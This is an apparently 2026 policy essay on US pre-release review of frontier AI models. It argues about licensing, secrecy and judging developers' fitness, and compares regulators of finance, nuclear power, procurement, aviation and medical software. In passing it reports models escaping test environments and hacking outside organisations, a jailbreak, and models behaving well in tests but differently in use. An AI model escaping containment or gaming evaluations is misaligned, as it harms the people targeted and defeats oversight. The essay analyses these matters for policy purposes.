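A bank in the trusted-partner programme can use its early access to find and fix security flaws in its software, and any member can start building products before its competitors. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* suggested that membership might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America" and reported widespread confusion about the programme.

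The order gives the purposes of early access but no criteria for choosing between applicants. A rural hospital and a large cybersecurity company could both claim to serve those purposes. The order also doesn't specify who makes the final decision. Developers are to "collaborate" with the government on the selection, which could mean that officials comment on a company's list, strike names from it or write it themselves. OpenAI's phrase about sharing its partners' participation with the government fits the first reading, while Altman's complaint about the government "picking the customers" fits the last.

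The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, warned that an administration could secretly admit the Republican National Committee and exclude the Democratic National Committee before an election. The Center offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, but outsiders would have trouble detecting it without a public list or public criteria.

### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

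On 29 September, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord, a set of safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), described the accord as nonbinding.

The commitments gained dates on 3 December, when officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the milestones from the White House's statement:

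- By 31 December 2026, each company forms an internal team and hires an external auditor to monitor model safety. It also announces how it will introduce internal controls, including checks that models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, it has minimum standards for those controls in place and "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

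As reported, the milestones do not require a company to publish the auditor's findings or share them with the government. A company could therefore meet every deadline while officials learn little beyond the fact that it has an auditor. The milestones also set no consequence for missing a deadline.

On 4 October, Trump put one official in charge of AI policy by naming Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a Super Intelligence Force (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is now the administration's official term for AI in general. The force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026). According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the charter makes the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the Office of Personnel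 Management and a senior Pentagon official vice chairs, and lists Sacks as an outside participant.

So far, Clayton's job is to coordinate and recommend. The force has 120 days to report to Trump on subjects including standards for advanced models and the possible costs of excessive regulation, so its recommendations should arrive around February 2027. It is also considering whether the law should require developers to report security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards. At its first meeting, it set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure, and enforcement and accountability, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*.

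Clayton has publicly described the government's role as both policing developers and working with them. He said in October that Americans want to know that "the government is the cop on the beat" and that a developer is responsible if its product hacks a website. In the same interview, which MeriTalk reported, he called for a candid dialogue that keeps the government informed without holding developers back. Hindustan Times noted that he has also pointed to how the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve handle risk. Two House Democrats, Lori Trahan and Josh Gottheimer, doubted that a task force without authority from Congress would produce lasting protections.

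None of this has clearly settled who handles a given release, and a developer cannot look up whose agreement it needs. The order divides the work among the Treasury, the NSA, Homeland Security and others, while the Commerce Department holds the export-control powers. The White House has also been bringing in the officials who test models. In October the administration planned to move three senior people there from the Commerce Department's testing centre, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information.

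### Does this amount to licensing?

Under a licensing regime, an activity is illegal unless an official permits it. US law has no such ban on releasing unreviewed frontier models, and the order rules out using Section 3 to create one. Cairncross has also rejected the idea, saying in August that a "regulatory regime" would strangle growth and be obsolete within 48 hours.

The critics accept that the process is voluntary on paper. The Center for American Progress argues that no single step creates a licensing regime but that together the steps work like one, because the government now sets the standards for new models and decides who gets them early and when the public may have them. The charge is not confined to the administration's political opponents. *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay on the website of the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, made the same charge on the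 day of the limited GPT-5.6 launch. Its author had argued when Trump signed the order that it was setting up an involuntary preapproval regime, and saw the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as confirmation.

The public evidence for the three parts of the Center's claim varies in strength. It is good on timing, since OpenAI postponed a planned open launch when the government asked and went ahead after officials agreed. It is fairly good on early access, because Anthropic needed the government's consent to restore Mythos 5 to its partners and OpenAI told officials who its own partners were. It is weakest on standards, because the published threshold determines only which models the government reviews, and outsiders cannot tell whether the secret framework contains a standard that a model must meet before release.

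The argument also depends on why OpenAI agreed. The Center says it is "certain" that the company had noticed what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. That is very likely, but it does not prove that OpenAI agreed because it felt threatened. OpenAI also had a contract to provide AI services to the Defense Department, and it may have considered the 12 days a minor concession to keep good relations with a customer. Outsiders could not have told which motive led it to agree. The best evidence for the White House's position would be a developer that declined a similar request, released its model anyway and suffered no penalty.

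"Licensing" is therefore an inaccurate term for the law, but it is a fair description of what happened to GPT-5.6. The informal process is in one respect harder on developers, because a licence applicant usually has a form to fill in, a list of requirements and someone to appeal to after a refusal. OpenAI received a request from the government and later its go-ahead, and no published rule governed the time in between.

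### The case for secrecy and informality

Cairncross mainly argues that AI changes faster than regulation can. He wants a "flexible" structure that encourages companies and the government to share information, and recent events give him some support. The order appeared on 2 June, Amazon reported the Fable 5 jailbreak nine days later, and by August officials were responding to incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had escaped test environments and hacked outside organisations. A detailed rule written in May would probably have missed some of that. BGR argued more modestly that a voluntary framework is a workable place to start, even for people who dislike the length of the review window.

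There are also reasonable grounds for keeping the tests themselves secret. If the government published its cyber benchmark, developers could train their models to score just under the threshold, and attackers could learn which skills the NSA considers most dangerous. Developers have their own reasons to want confidentiality, since companies that take part may be asked how they built and trained their models. The Congressional Research Service warned that hackers could target government systems holding such details.

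These reasons do not apply to the whole framework. An attacker would learn very little from knowing who qualifies as a trusted partner, how long the partner stage may last or which official answers a developer's questions. The White House does not seem to base its refusal on classification alone. According to tportal, an official told Axios that unclassified material would not necessarily become public.

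The secrecy may also favour large companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wanted the White House to publish the framework, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The three companies that commented on the draft can plan their next releases around it. A smaller developer that has not seen the criteria may not find out that its model is covered until it asks, and it may not know whom to ask. The exemption for open-weight models helps some small developers, but not those with closed models.

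### What the process examines

The published and reported parts of the process look at different things:

| Part of the process | What it examines | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Classified cyber benchmark | The model | The published order |
| Government access for up to 30 days | The model, and possibly the developer's own testing | The published order |
| Choice of trusted partners | The organisations that will use the model | The published order and OpenAI's announcement |
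| Request to delay a public launch | Unknown | OpenAI's and Altman's statements |
| Internal controls, external auditor and board committee | The developer | The White House's statement on the Accord |
| Mandatory incident reports, still under consideration | The developer's conduct after a failure | Clayton's remarks and press reports of the charter |

The parts before a release therefore focus on the model. The main exception is that officials with early access may ask, as the Congressional Research Service expected, about the developer's training data and the results of its own attempts to break the safeguards. The answers would give some indication of how carefully the company works, but the order does not direct anyone to judge that.

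The Accord contains the checks on the developer, but neither the order nor the reported milestones link them to a release. A company that has not hired an auditor by 31 December could still submit a model for review in January. Officials might well hold the missing auditor against it, as they held Anthropic's handling of its customer list against it in June, but they have published nothing on whether they would.

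## Why judge the developer as well as the model?

A government could judge each model by its test results alone, much as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges a new drug. *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball, 2026) discussed such an "FDA for AI" in May 2026, after reports that the White House planned to vet frontier models before release.

The case for judging the company as well as the model rests on four claims: tests miss some dangers, some risks arise inside the company before any release, models and their safeguards change after release, and the developer holds most of the information about all of this. If these claims are true, a developer's behavior is evidence about how dangerous its models are likely to be. All four have good support, but they justify rules for companies more clearly than they justify treating companies differently according to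 how much officials trust them.

### Tests miss some dangers

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether drug-style approval would suit frontier AI. Under approval regulation, as the paper defines it, a regulator makes a firm test its product and uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. According to the paper, this works for drugs partly because regulators know most of what can go wrong. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, so researchers have established ways to measure liver damage and estimate how likely it is.

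Frontier AI has no comparable list of harms with known probabilities. One common way to look for dangers is red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into dangerous behaviour, but they tend to try only what they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Test results can also mislead, because a model may have seen the questions during training or learned to behave well in tests and differently in use. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) had already warned that dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly and go undetected.

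But a careful developer works with the same imperfect tests as a careless one, and it can release a dangerous model in good faith if nobody knows how to detect the danger. Care helps with dangers that more effort could reveal, because a careful company is more likely to run an extra test and to act on a worrying result. That should make a dangerous release less likely.

A government could also respond by improving the tests. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes an approval scheme modelled on the certification of aircraft designs. It lists unreliable experiments among the main obstacles, but also points out that there are few frontier models to regulate and that developers build them in a fairly standard way. Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval either. They note that drug approval took most of a century to develop, and that the US drug law of 1906 gave officials no power to block a drug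 before sale.

### Some risks arise inside the company

The fullest argument for regulating companies comes from Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Dean Ball went on to advise the White House on AI, and Ketan Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. They describe several dangers that an examination of a finished model would not reveal:

- A foreign government steals a valuable training method from a poorly guarded developer and builds powerful models of its own.
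- An employee whom the company failed to vet sabotages its safety systems.
- The company quietly abolishes an internal check on risky decisions.
- It uses an unreleased model itself, for instance to trade on financial markets.

Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a model that can carry out complex tasks but lacks dangerous biological knowledge, and a weaker model that has that knowledge. Both models could pass if they were tested separately.

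Drug regulators worry less about unreleased products because, as Carpenter and Ezell observe, a failed drug sits on a shelf and few people would want to steal it for another use. But an unreleased AI model may be well worth stealing. It can also do damage during development, as the escapes from test environments in summer 2026 showed.

Withholding permission to release a model would not prevent most of this. A company that may not sell its model can still use it internally, and may do so more if it has no other way to earn back the cost of training. *Certified Safe* would therefore have the regulator authorise large training runs before they begin, but it still counts unsanctioned internal use among the scheme's main enforcement problems. Internal risks are thus a stronger argument for rules on security and staff vetting than for a test of fitness at release. They still have some bearing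 on release, because an insider who could tamper with a developer's safety systems could also tamper with the test results it sends to the government.

### Models and safeguards change after release

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that frontier AI is more like banking than drugs. Nothing a manufacturer does after shipping a pill will usually make it more dangerous, but a failure in a bank's processes can turn a safe financial product into a risky one overnight. They write that there is "no such thing as a safe model per se", because the safety of a widely used system depends on continuous monitoring.

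Anthropic tightened Fable 5's safeguards before restoring the model. A developer could as easily loosen its safeguards when customers complain, and test results from before the change would no longer describe what the public was using. Developers can also give a model more computing time to work on each answer, which often improves its performance without further training. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that existing legal thresholds for computing power count only what developers use in training.

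Such changes are awkward for an approval regime, which needs a definite product to approve. Carpenter and Ezell ask when a modified model becomes a new one. Further training on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour, and so can the software that connects it to other tools. If every small change needed fresh approval, the regulator would soon have more applications than it could handle, but if no small change needed it, the original approval would quickly go out of date.

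In his June 2026 essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, Ball argues that developers can learn what good safeguards look like only from large-scale use by real people. He thinks that if Fable had stayed online, Anthropic could have improved its safeguards quickly. If he is right, even long testing before release will miss some problems, so officials have good reason to ask whether the developer will find and fix them after release.

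Drug regulators can also act after approval. They can order new warnings, require further studies or take a drug off the market, and an AI regulator could have similar powers over each model without assessing the company. However, Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of the drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do follow-up studies. A regulator that relies on such commitments when it approves a product would benefit from knowing which companies keep them.

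This argument applies best to models that run on the developer's own servers. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so the developer's conduct after release matters much less than its decision to publish the model.

### The developer holds most of the information

The FDA follows drug trials on roughly the same schedule as the company running them. Bank regulators receive hundreds of indicators from each institution every quarter, and Carpenter and Ezell count more than 60,000 bank examiners employed by US government agencies in 2022. Nobody watches AI developers that closely. Carpenter and Ezell say a regulator could decide on partial information because it knows of a developer but hasn't seen all its tests, has seen the original model but not a modified version, or doesn't know that a laboratory exists.

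Public disclosure by AI developers is incomplete. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites an index that scored 14 major developers on their openness in 2024. They averaged 47% for disclosing risks and 31% for disclosing what they did to reduce those risks. Governments may receive more information in private, but they still rely on developers for basic facts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) examined schemes in the EU, the US and the UK and found that none had an independent technical way to check how much computing power a developer had used, or whether it had reported every relevant training run.

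Even an honest developer can't share information it doesn't have. *The California Report* argues that developers alone cannot fully understand the technology's risks, and it recommends assessment by independent outsiders, under the motto "trust but verify". The developer's honesty still matters, because these outsiders usually need its permission and access to its systems.

The rules also affect what developers try to find out. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if discovering a dangerous property brings a model under regulation, developers will have a reason not to look for one. Marking developers down for every problem they report would create the same incentive, so officials would have to give them credit for reporting problems openly.

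### Covering a company without grading it

Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that a law on frontier AI should apply to large developers, not to particular models or uses. They mostly discuss what should trigger the law, and they mainly criticize thresholds based on training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. That month, OpenAI released o1, which did better with more time to think, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The bill would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini, even though it outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and programming.

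Training compute is also hard to define. Legislators would have to decide whether it includes failed training runs, or the compute a developer uses to generate artificial training data. Companies could exploit the definition to stay just under the threshold. Rules on how models are used have a different weakness, because customers can seldom detect a dangerous tendency a model acquired in training.

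Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a law might instead cover any company that spends over $1 billion a year on research and development for general-purpose AI. Spending is easier for legislators to follow than training methods, and a high threshold spares start-ups. A company could try to split its spending between subsidiaries, but courts and regulators already have ways to treat related firms as one. They take more seriously the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to smaller developers that the law does not cover, and admit they have no very good answer to it.

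The FRONTIER Act, a pending bill introduced in the House in July 2026, uses similar triggers. It would require ongoing outside assessment of developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion over three years, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* in the opinion newsletter Amuse on X.

Model thresholds are still useful. *The California Report* advises legislators to match the threshold to the purpose of the law. Headcount or revenue suits a law meant to protect small firms, while test results suit one meant to prevent the misuse of a specific capability. The classified cyber benchmark in the US process fits the second purpose, although nobody can test a model until the developer has built it.

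None of these proposals requires officials to decide which companies deserve trust. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, two developers above the spending threshold could have identical duties even if one had a far better record. Someone could accept all four claims about tests, internal risks, later changes and information and still want the same rules for everyone. The case for judging fitness also depends on the claim that developers differ in ways that help predict which of them will release something dangerous.

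That claim is harder to support. The advocacy group ARI says that, within two years, all three leading developers have retreated from their safety promises or found ways around them. ARI campaigns for binding federal rules, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But if ARI is right, past promises are little help in distinguishing the three, and competitive pressure may explain their behaviour better than character does.

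Money could have the same effect. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article, cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade and cannot cancel about 80% of it. It argues that such commitments, together with pressure from public shareholders, would discourage any pause. A company that held back a model when the company was smaller might not do so again with those bills to pay. This weakens the case for judging a developer by its past character, but a regulator could still learn something from its debts, its ownership and who inside the company can stop a release.

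### A worked example

If developers do differ, simple probability shows how much the difference should matter. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that before any testing, officials think a new model from developer A has a 95% chance of being safe and one from developer B has a 70% chance. These estimates are called priors. A safe model passes the government's test 95% of the time, and an unsafe one passes 30% of the time because the test misses some dangers. Officials will allow a release only if a model that has passed has at most a 5% chance of being unsafe.

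Out of 1,000 models like B's, 700 would be safe and 665 of those would pass. Another 300 would be unsafe and 90 of those would pass. So 90 of the 755 passing models would be dangerous, or 11.9%. In general, if *p* is the prior chance that the model is safe, *s* the pass rate for safe models and *u* the pass rate for unsafe ones, then:

chance of danger after a pass = (1 − *p*) × *u* ÷ [(1 − *p*) × *u* + *p* × *s*]

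| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of danger before the test | 5% | 30% |
| Chance of danger after a pass, if 30% of unsafe models pass | 1.6% | 11.9% |
| Chance of danger after a pass, if 5% of unsafe models pass | 0.3% | 2.2% |

With the weak test, only A meets the 5% limit, although both models got the same result. With the stronger test, both meet it. Trust in the developer therefore matters most where tests are weak. To meet the limit, a model that passes the weak test needs a prior of about 86%, while one that passes the stronger test needs only 50%.

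Refusing B would block about seven safe models for every dangerous one. Officials could instead give B's model a second test. If that test were as good as the weak test and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, passing both would lower the chance that the model is dangerous to 4.1%, and officials could allow its release. Repeating the first test, or using another that misses the same dangers, would lower that chance much less.

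A developer's conduct can also make the test less reliable. If B trained its models on the test questions, and 60% of its unsafe models passed as a result, the chance that a passing model was unsafe would rise to about 21%. Officials who thought only 30% of unsafe models passed would badly underestimate that chance.

### Newcomers and biased priors

A new developer has no record, so officials would have to guess its prior. If they chose 80%, its model would still have a 7.3% chance of being dangerous after passing the weak test, and they would refuse the release despite having no evidence against the developer. The developer could not then build a record of safe releases. Passing the stronger test would lower the chance to 1.3%, and officials would allow the release.

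Reputation already counts in drug regulation. Carpenter and Ezell write that being "perceived well by the regulator" can improve a firm's chance of approval and shorten the wait. They see this as useful because it gives a company that wants approval for future drugs a reason to behave well now. But established firms have had more time to build a good reputation, and they may also influence what counts as good conduct. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the regulatory proposals of five leading developers and notes that some competitors had pushed back.

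The formula takes the priors as given, so it cannot correct for officials' prejudice. Suppose B's models are really as safe as A's, but officials put B at 70% because they dislike its executives' politics. They would calculate an 11.9% chance of danger and refuse a model whose true chance was 1.6%. If they overrated a friendly company by the same amount, they would approve a model with an 11.9% chance of danger, believing it was 1.6%. Near the limit, even a small bias can change the decision. Lowering a prior from 88% to 84% raises the calculated chance of danger under the weak test from 4.1% to 5.7%, which turns an approval into a refusal, and an outsider would find it hard to show that the lower prior was unreasonable.

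Ball, in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, opposes FDA-style licensing partly because both the AI industry and its opponents could put political pressure on the licensing body. A test of developers' fitness would give both groups another estimate to influence. If the initial estimate of a developer were too generous, experience might eventually expose the error, perhaps through an accident. An estimate that was too harsh could last much longer, because a developer barred from releasing its models has little chance to show that they are safe.

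## How do regulators in other industries judge whether a firm is fit?

Several regulators already judge companies as well as products, and all of them risk being biased or permanently excluding a company. UK financial regulators and US nuclear regulators assess a firm before it may operate. Under US procurement law, the government considers whether it can safely do business with a contractor. Aviation and medical-software regulators have gone further by trying to rely on companies' own checks.

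| Regime | Test | Main evidence | Who decides | If the firm fails | Route back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK finance | Whether the firm is "fit and proper" | Past offences, managers, internal controls, dealings with regulators | Financial Conduct Authority, with recourse to a tribunal | It gets no permission to operate, or loses it | A new application, with evidence of change |
| US nuclear power | Technical and financial qualifications, and character | Hearings, inspectors' views, record of violations | Nuclear Regulatory Commission, with court review | Refusal, suspension or extra conditions | Meeting the conditions |
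| US procurement | "Present responsibility" | Convictions, official findings, the firm's response to misconduct | A designated official in each agency | No new federal contracts | Reform, a written agreement or the end of the exclusion |
| US aviation | Whether the firm is qualified to certify on the government's behalf | Staff, facilities, relevant experience | Federal Aviation Administration | Loss of some or all delegated powers | Gradual return of those powers |
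| US medical software (pilot only) | "Excellence" as an organisation | Company processes and performance data | Food and Drug Administration | Ordinary product review | None needed |

### Finance

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can refuse or withdraw a UK financial firm's permission to operate if the firm is not "fit and proper". *COND 2.5 Suitability* sets out the statutory test and the FCA's guidance on it. The statute lists some of the relevant factors, including the complexity of the business, the skill and integrity of its managers, and the risk that criminals could use it. Another factor is whether and how the firm has met the FCA's requests for information, so the FCA can judge a bank less suitable for handing over documents late and after an argument, even if it hands over all of them.

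The guidance adds 20 more detailed considerations. Some concern the past, such as convictions, investigations by other regulators and refused licences. Others concern how the firm works now, such as whether its board understands the business and whether the firm has tested its reporting systems. Few of them decide the outcome on their own. If another regulator once investigated the firm, for instance, the FCA looks at how the firm was involved and how the investigation ended.

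Senior staff face a separate test. The FCA's *Fit and Proper test for Employees and Senior Personnel* (2026) gives most weight to honesty, integrity and reputation, to competence, and to financial soundness. A criminal conviction does not automatically disqualify a candidate. The FCA considers how serious the offence was, how the candidate explains it, how long ago it happened, whether it is relevant to the job and whether the candidate has reformed. A dismissal for alcohol abuse counts only if it relates to the person's continuing ability to do the work. The FCA says it is impossible to write a definitive list of relevant matters.

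Firms do much of the checking themselves. They must satisfy themselves that a candidate is fit before they ask for approval, and must tell the FCA if they later find grounds for withdrawing it. They must also review their senior managers and certified staff every year, according to Akin Gump's *Upper Tribunal Clarifies FCA’s Powers Regarding Non-Financial Misconduct by Regulated Individuals*.

The case of Frensham, a financial adviser, tested how closely misconduct must relate to the job. A court had convicted him of a sexual offence involving a child. In January 2019 the FCA's enforcement team told him it was recommending a ban to the agency's Regulatory Decisions Committee, and the ban followed in October 2020. Cohen & Gresser's *Non Financial Misconduct reassessed in light of Frensham* (2021) lists the FCA's three reasons: he lacked the integrity his role required, he had harmed public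 confidence in the industry, and he had not been transparent.

Frensham challenged the decision in the Upper Tribunal, which is independent of the FCA. The tribunal saw "considerable distance" between the crime and his professional work and found that the FCA had failed to "forge the necessary link", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. If the ban had rested on the conviction alone, the tribunal would have asked the FCA to reconsider. But it upheld the ban because of how he had behaved in connection with the offence and because he had not been open with the regulator.

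The ruling protects people from losing their livelihood over conduct that has little to do with their work, even when that conduct is repellent. Under the ruling, if an agency cannot show that an offence matters to the job, it may still be able to show that the person should have disclosed the offence.

A detailed test can also pass people who should fail. In 2010 the FCA's predecessor approved Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister with little experience of banking, as chair of the Co-operative Bank. Three years later the bank disclosed a capital shortfall of £1.5 billion.

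### Nuclear power

The Atomic Energy Act lets the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ask reactor applicants about their technical and financial qualifications and about "the character of the applicant". The Act does not define character, so the NRC had to work out what it meant in practice after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

In March 1979 an accident badly damaged the plant's Unit 2 reactor. Unit 1 was already shut down for refuelling, and the NRC ordered its operator, Metropolitan Edison, to keep it shut until a public hearing had established that the company could run it safely. The appeal judge Stapleton (1985), in *In Re Three Mile Island Alert, Inc*, recounts what followed. (The episode is separate from today's plan to reopen the plant, on which Hall (2026) reported in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission panel hears worries, but mostly support*.)

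The NRC gave a licensing board of one lawyer and two scientists a written list of questions about the company. The board had to determine whether the operating staff were qualified, what the NRC's inspectors thought of the managers, and whether the managers' actions during the accident revealed faults they had to correct first. It also had to compare the plant's rule violations and reported incidents with figures for the whole industry.

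The NRC had expected 60 days of hearings, but the board held 155. The record grew to more than 100,000 pages. Anyone who had joined the case, including the state government and local residents, could cross-examine the company's managers.

The evidence about the company's honesty got worse as the case went on. The board reopened the hearing to examine claims that operators had cheated on their licensing exams. A Unit 2 operator had also alleged that staff falsified leak tests before the accident, and in February 1984 Metropolitan Edison pleaded guilty to falsifying the results. The board had approved the company's management in 1981 without considering the leak tests, because a criminal investigation was still under way and the board lacked the information.

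By the time of the plea, a new subsidiary, GPU Nuclear, ran Unit 1. Eight of its 12 senior officers had joined the group since the accident, and it employed 55 people to train staff, up from seven under the old operator. It had also added three outside directors, who formed a safety committee with its own staff and budget.

The NRC therefore had to decide what an old crime showed about a reorganised company. It first asked whether the people probably responsible still held important jobs. If they did, the reorganisation would be "a change only in name". If they had gone, the NRC would ask whether the new staff, structure and procedures gave reasonable assurance that nobody would repeat the crime. It concluded that the changes did. Most of the people who had run Unit 2 before the accident would need the NRC's approval to hold responsible positions at Unit 1, and the company had to keep the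 safety committee.

The company had to meet 155 conditions. In May 1985, almost six years after the shutdown order, the NRC allowed Unit 1 to restart.

The state of Pennsylvania and several groups went to court because the NRC had refused to hold further hearings on the falsified tests. They pointed out that three men with ties to the earlier management were still at the corporate group, including its chairman and its president. Stapleton's court upheld the NRC. It accepted that the tests had been a serious problem but found the agency could reasonably treat them as no longer significant for Unit 1. Another judge disagreed and, in an opinion reproduced in Cetient's *Aamodt v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called for full public disclosure of the serious charges against the management.

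The dissent has a point. The NRC had spent years questioning managers in public, but on the most serious charge against the company it relied heavily on its own staff's investigations, which opponents had no chance to test at a hearing. Its method was still better than a general verdict on the company's character, because the NRC looked for the people behind the offence and asked whether they could repeat it.

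The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has since made it harder to bring up a company's character. In the summary of a 2022 ruling on a licence transfer, it says that claims about character need a "direct and obvious link" to the decision at hand. Past violations count only if they are relevant to an issue the agency has to decide. That keeps old grievances out of licensing hearings, but it may also exclude a pattern of small lapses, none of which has an obvious link to the decision.

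### Procurement

US government agencies may award contracts only to "responsible" companies. Under *Subpart 9.4* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for government purchases, an official can suspend a contractor during an investigation or debar it, which usually excludes it from new contracts for up to three years. The grounds include fraud, bribery and false statements. Agencies can act on their own findings, so a conviction is not always necessary (Congressional Research Service, 2015).

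The regulation allows exclusion only to protect the government and forbids its use as punishment. Officials must therefore decide whether the contractor is responsible now, however badly it behaved before. The regulation lists 17 factors for them to consider, and most concern what the company did about the misconduct:

- Did it have effective internal controls before the investigation began?
- Did it report the problem promptly and share the results of its own investigation?
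- Did it discipline the people responsible?
- Was the wrongdoing widespread, and did senior people tolerate it?
- Do the managers accept how serious it was, and has the company had time to put things right?

The last of the 17 factors on the list lets officials consider anything else appropriate to the case. Once an official establishes a ground for debarment, the contractor has to show that it is now responsible.

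A contractor receives written notice and normally has 30 days to reply. Under a rule change published by Justia (2025), an official who allows more time should set a new deadline. Officials can also send a "pre-notice letter", which raises a concern without excluding anyone. Such a letter would have helped Anthropic in June 2026, because it would have learned what worried officials before they issued an order.

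A company loses access to new contracts across the executive branch as soon as an official *proposes* to debar it, so its reply can come too late to prevent lost business, even if the official turns out to be wrong. The law firm Wiley, in *FAR Council Issues Long Awaited Final Rule*, called the recent revision of the regulation a missed opportunity to change this. Under the parallel rules for grants and loans, a proposal alone does not exclude anyone. The government does have a reason to act first, since a fraudulent supplier could win several more contracts in a month.

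Many cases end in an agreement. The official may decide not to exclude the company if it promises, for example, to set up and maintain better controls. If the company has been indicted for or convicted of a felony, the Defense Department's supplementary rule, *209.406-1 General*, also requires officials to find that its ethical standards "are in place and are working" before they make that decision. They therefore need evidence that staff follow any new policies the company has written.

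Agreements give a company a reason to reform, but officials do not have to treat similar offenders alike. An agency head may also do business with an excluded company for a "compelling reason". The Pentagon would probably find such a reason if only one company could build a certain missile.

### Aviation

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relied on Boeing more literally than any of these agencies rely on the firms they regulate. Federal law lets the FAA delegate tests, inspections and even the issuing of certificates to a "qualified private person". A company that wants to certify on the FAA's behalf must have enough staff and facilities, and experience with the agency's requirements. Boeing selected and paid the employees who checked its designs for the government.

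Delegation is practical because a large aircraft involves a vast number of technical approvals, the manufacturer employs the people who understand the design best, and the FAA could not easily hire enough engineers to repeat their work. The FAA can also withdraw a delegation at any time, for any reason it considers appropriate.

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor was giving false readings. Boeing had made the system much more powerful during development. In October 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities convened by the FAA found that the agency had received information about MCAS in fragments. The panel believed FAA staff would probably have demanded closer scrutiny if they had known the details.

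The US House transportation committee published the fullest account of the failure in September 2020. It found that some of the trust had been misplaced from the start, because the employees who represented the FAA also answered to Boeing. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS and called the outcome catastrophic. Employees who represented the FAA knew about the test and did not tell the agency. The committee also blamed the FAA, whose managers had sometimes overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour.

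Boeing would have done well on most tests of ability. It had decades of experience, and earlier versions of the 737 had a good safety record. The requirements for delegation focused on this kind of evidence and gave the FAA little sign that commercial pressure was affecting the people it relied on. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge.

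The FAA kept delegating certification work to Boeing, and it had few practical alternatives. In November 2019 it took over issuing the final certificate for each new 737 MAX. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf and prohibited companies from interfering with them. In 2022 the FAA renewed Boeing's wider delegation for three years, although the company had asked for five. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue some of the final certificates again, with the company and the FAA alternating weeks. This lets the FAA compare Boeing's work with its own, which it could not do under full delegation.

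### Medical software

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) came closest to judging developers before their products. It began its Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot in 2017 because software makers update their products far more often than makers of scanners or implants do. The FDA planned to appraise companies and let those that did well bring lower-risk software to market with a shorter review or none. It would then monitor how the software performed in use.

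Nine companies took part in the FDA's pilot, including Apple, Samsung, Roche and the small diabetes non-profit Tidepool. The FDA planned to judge them on patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and a "proactive culture". A proactive culture is hard to measure, and the agency spent much of the pilot working out what evidence could indicate each quality.

The legal basis was weak. In October 2018 three Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith, questioned whether the FDA had the authority for such a programme. US law required the agency to review devices and did not allow a good company to skip the review required of others. The FDA therefore tried out the approach alongside an existing procedure for novel devices of low or moderate risk.

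The FDA concluded in its final report, in September 2022, that it could not put the approach into practice under its current powers. It said that fast-changing technologies could benefit from a new form of regulation but that Congress would have to change the law first. The pilot did not establish whether companies with excellent processes make safer software, and it was unlikely to, because it had only nine volunteer companies and could test only one route to market.

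The agency gave a mainly legal reason for stopping the pilot, so the result is weak evidence for or against appraising companies in other industries. The pilot does show that a voluntary programme can leave an agency without the power to reward companies that do well. The current US review of frontier models also has no statute behind it.

### Features of the tests that work

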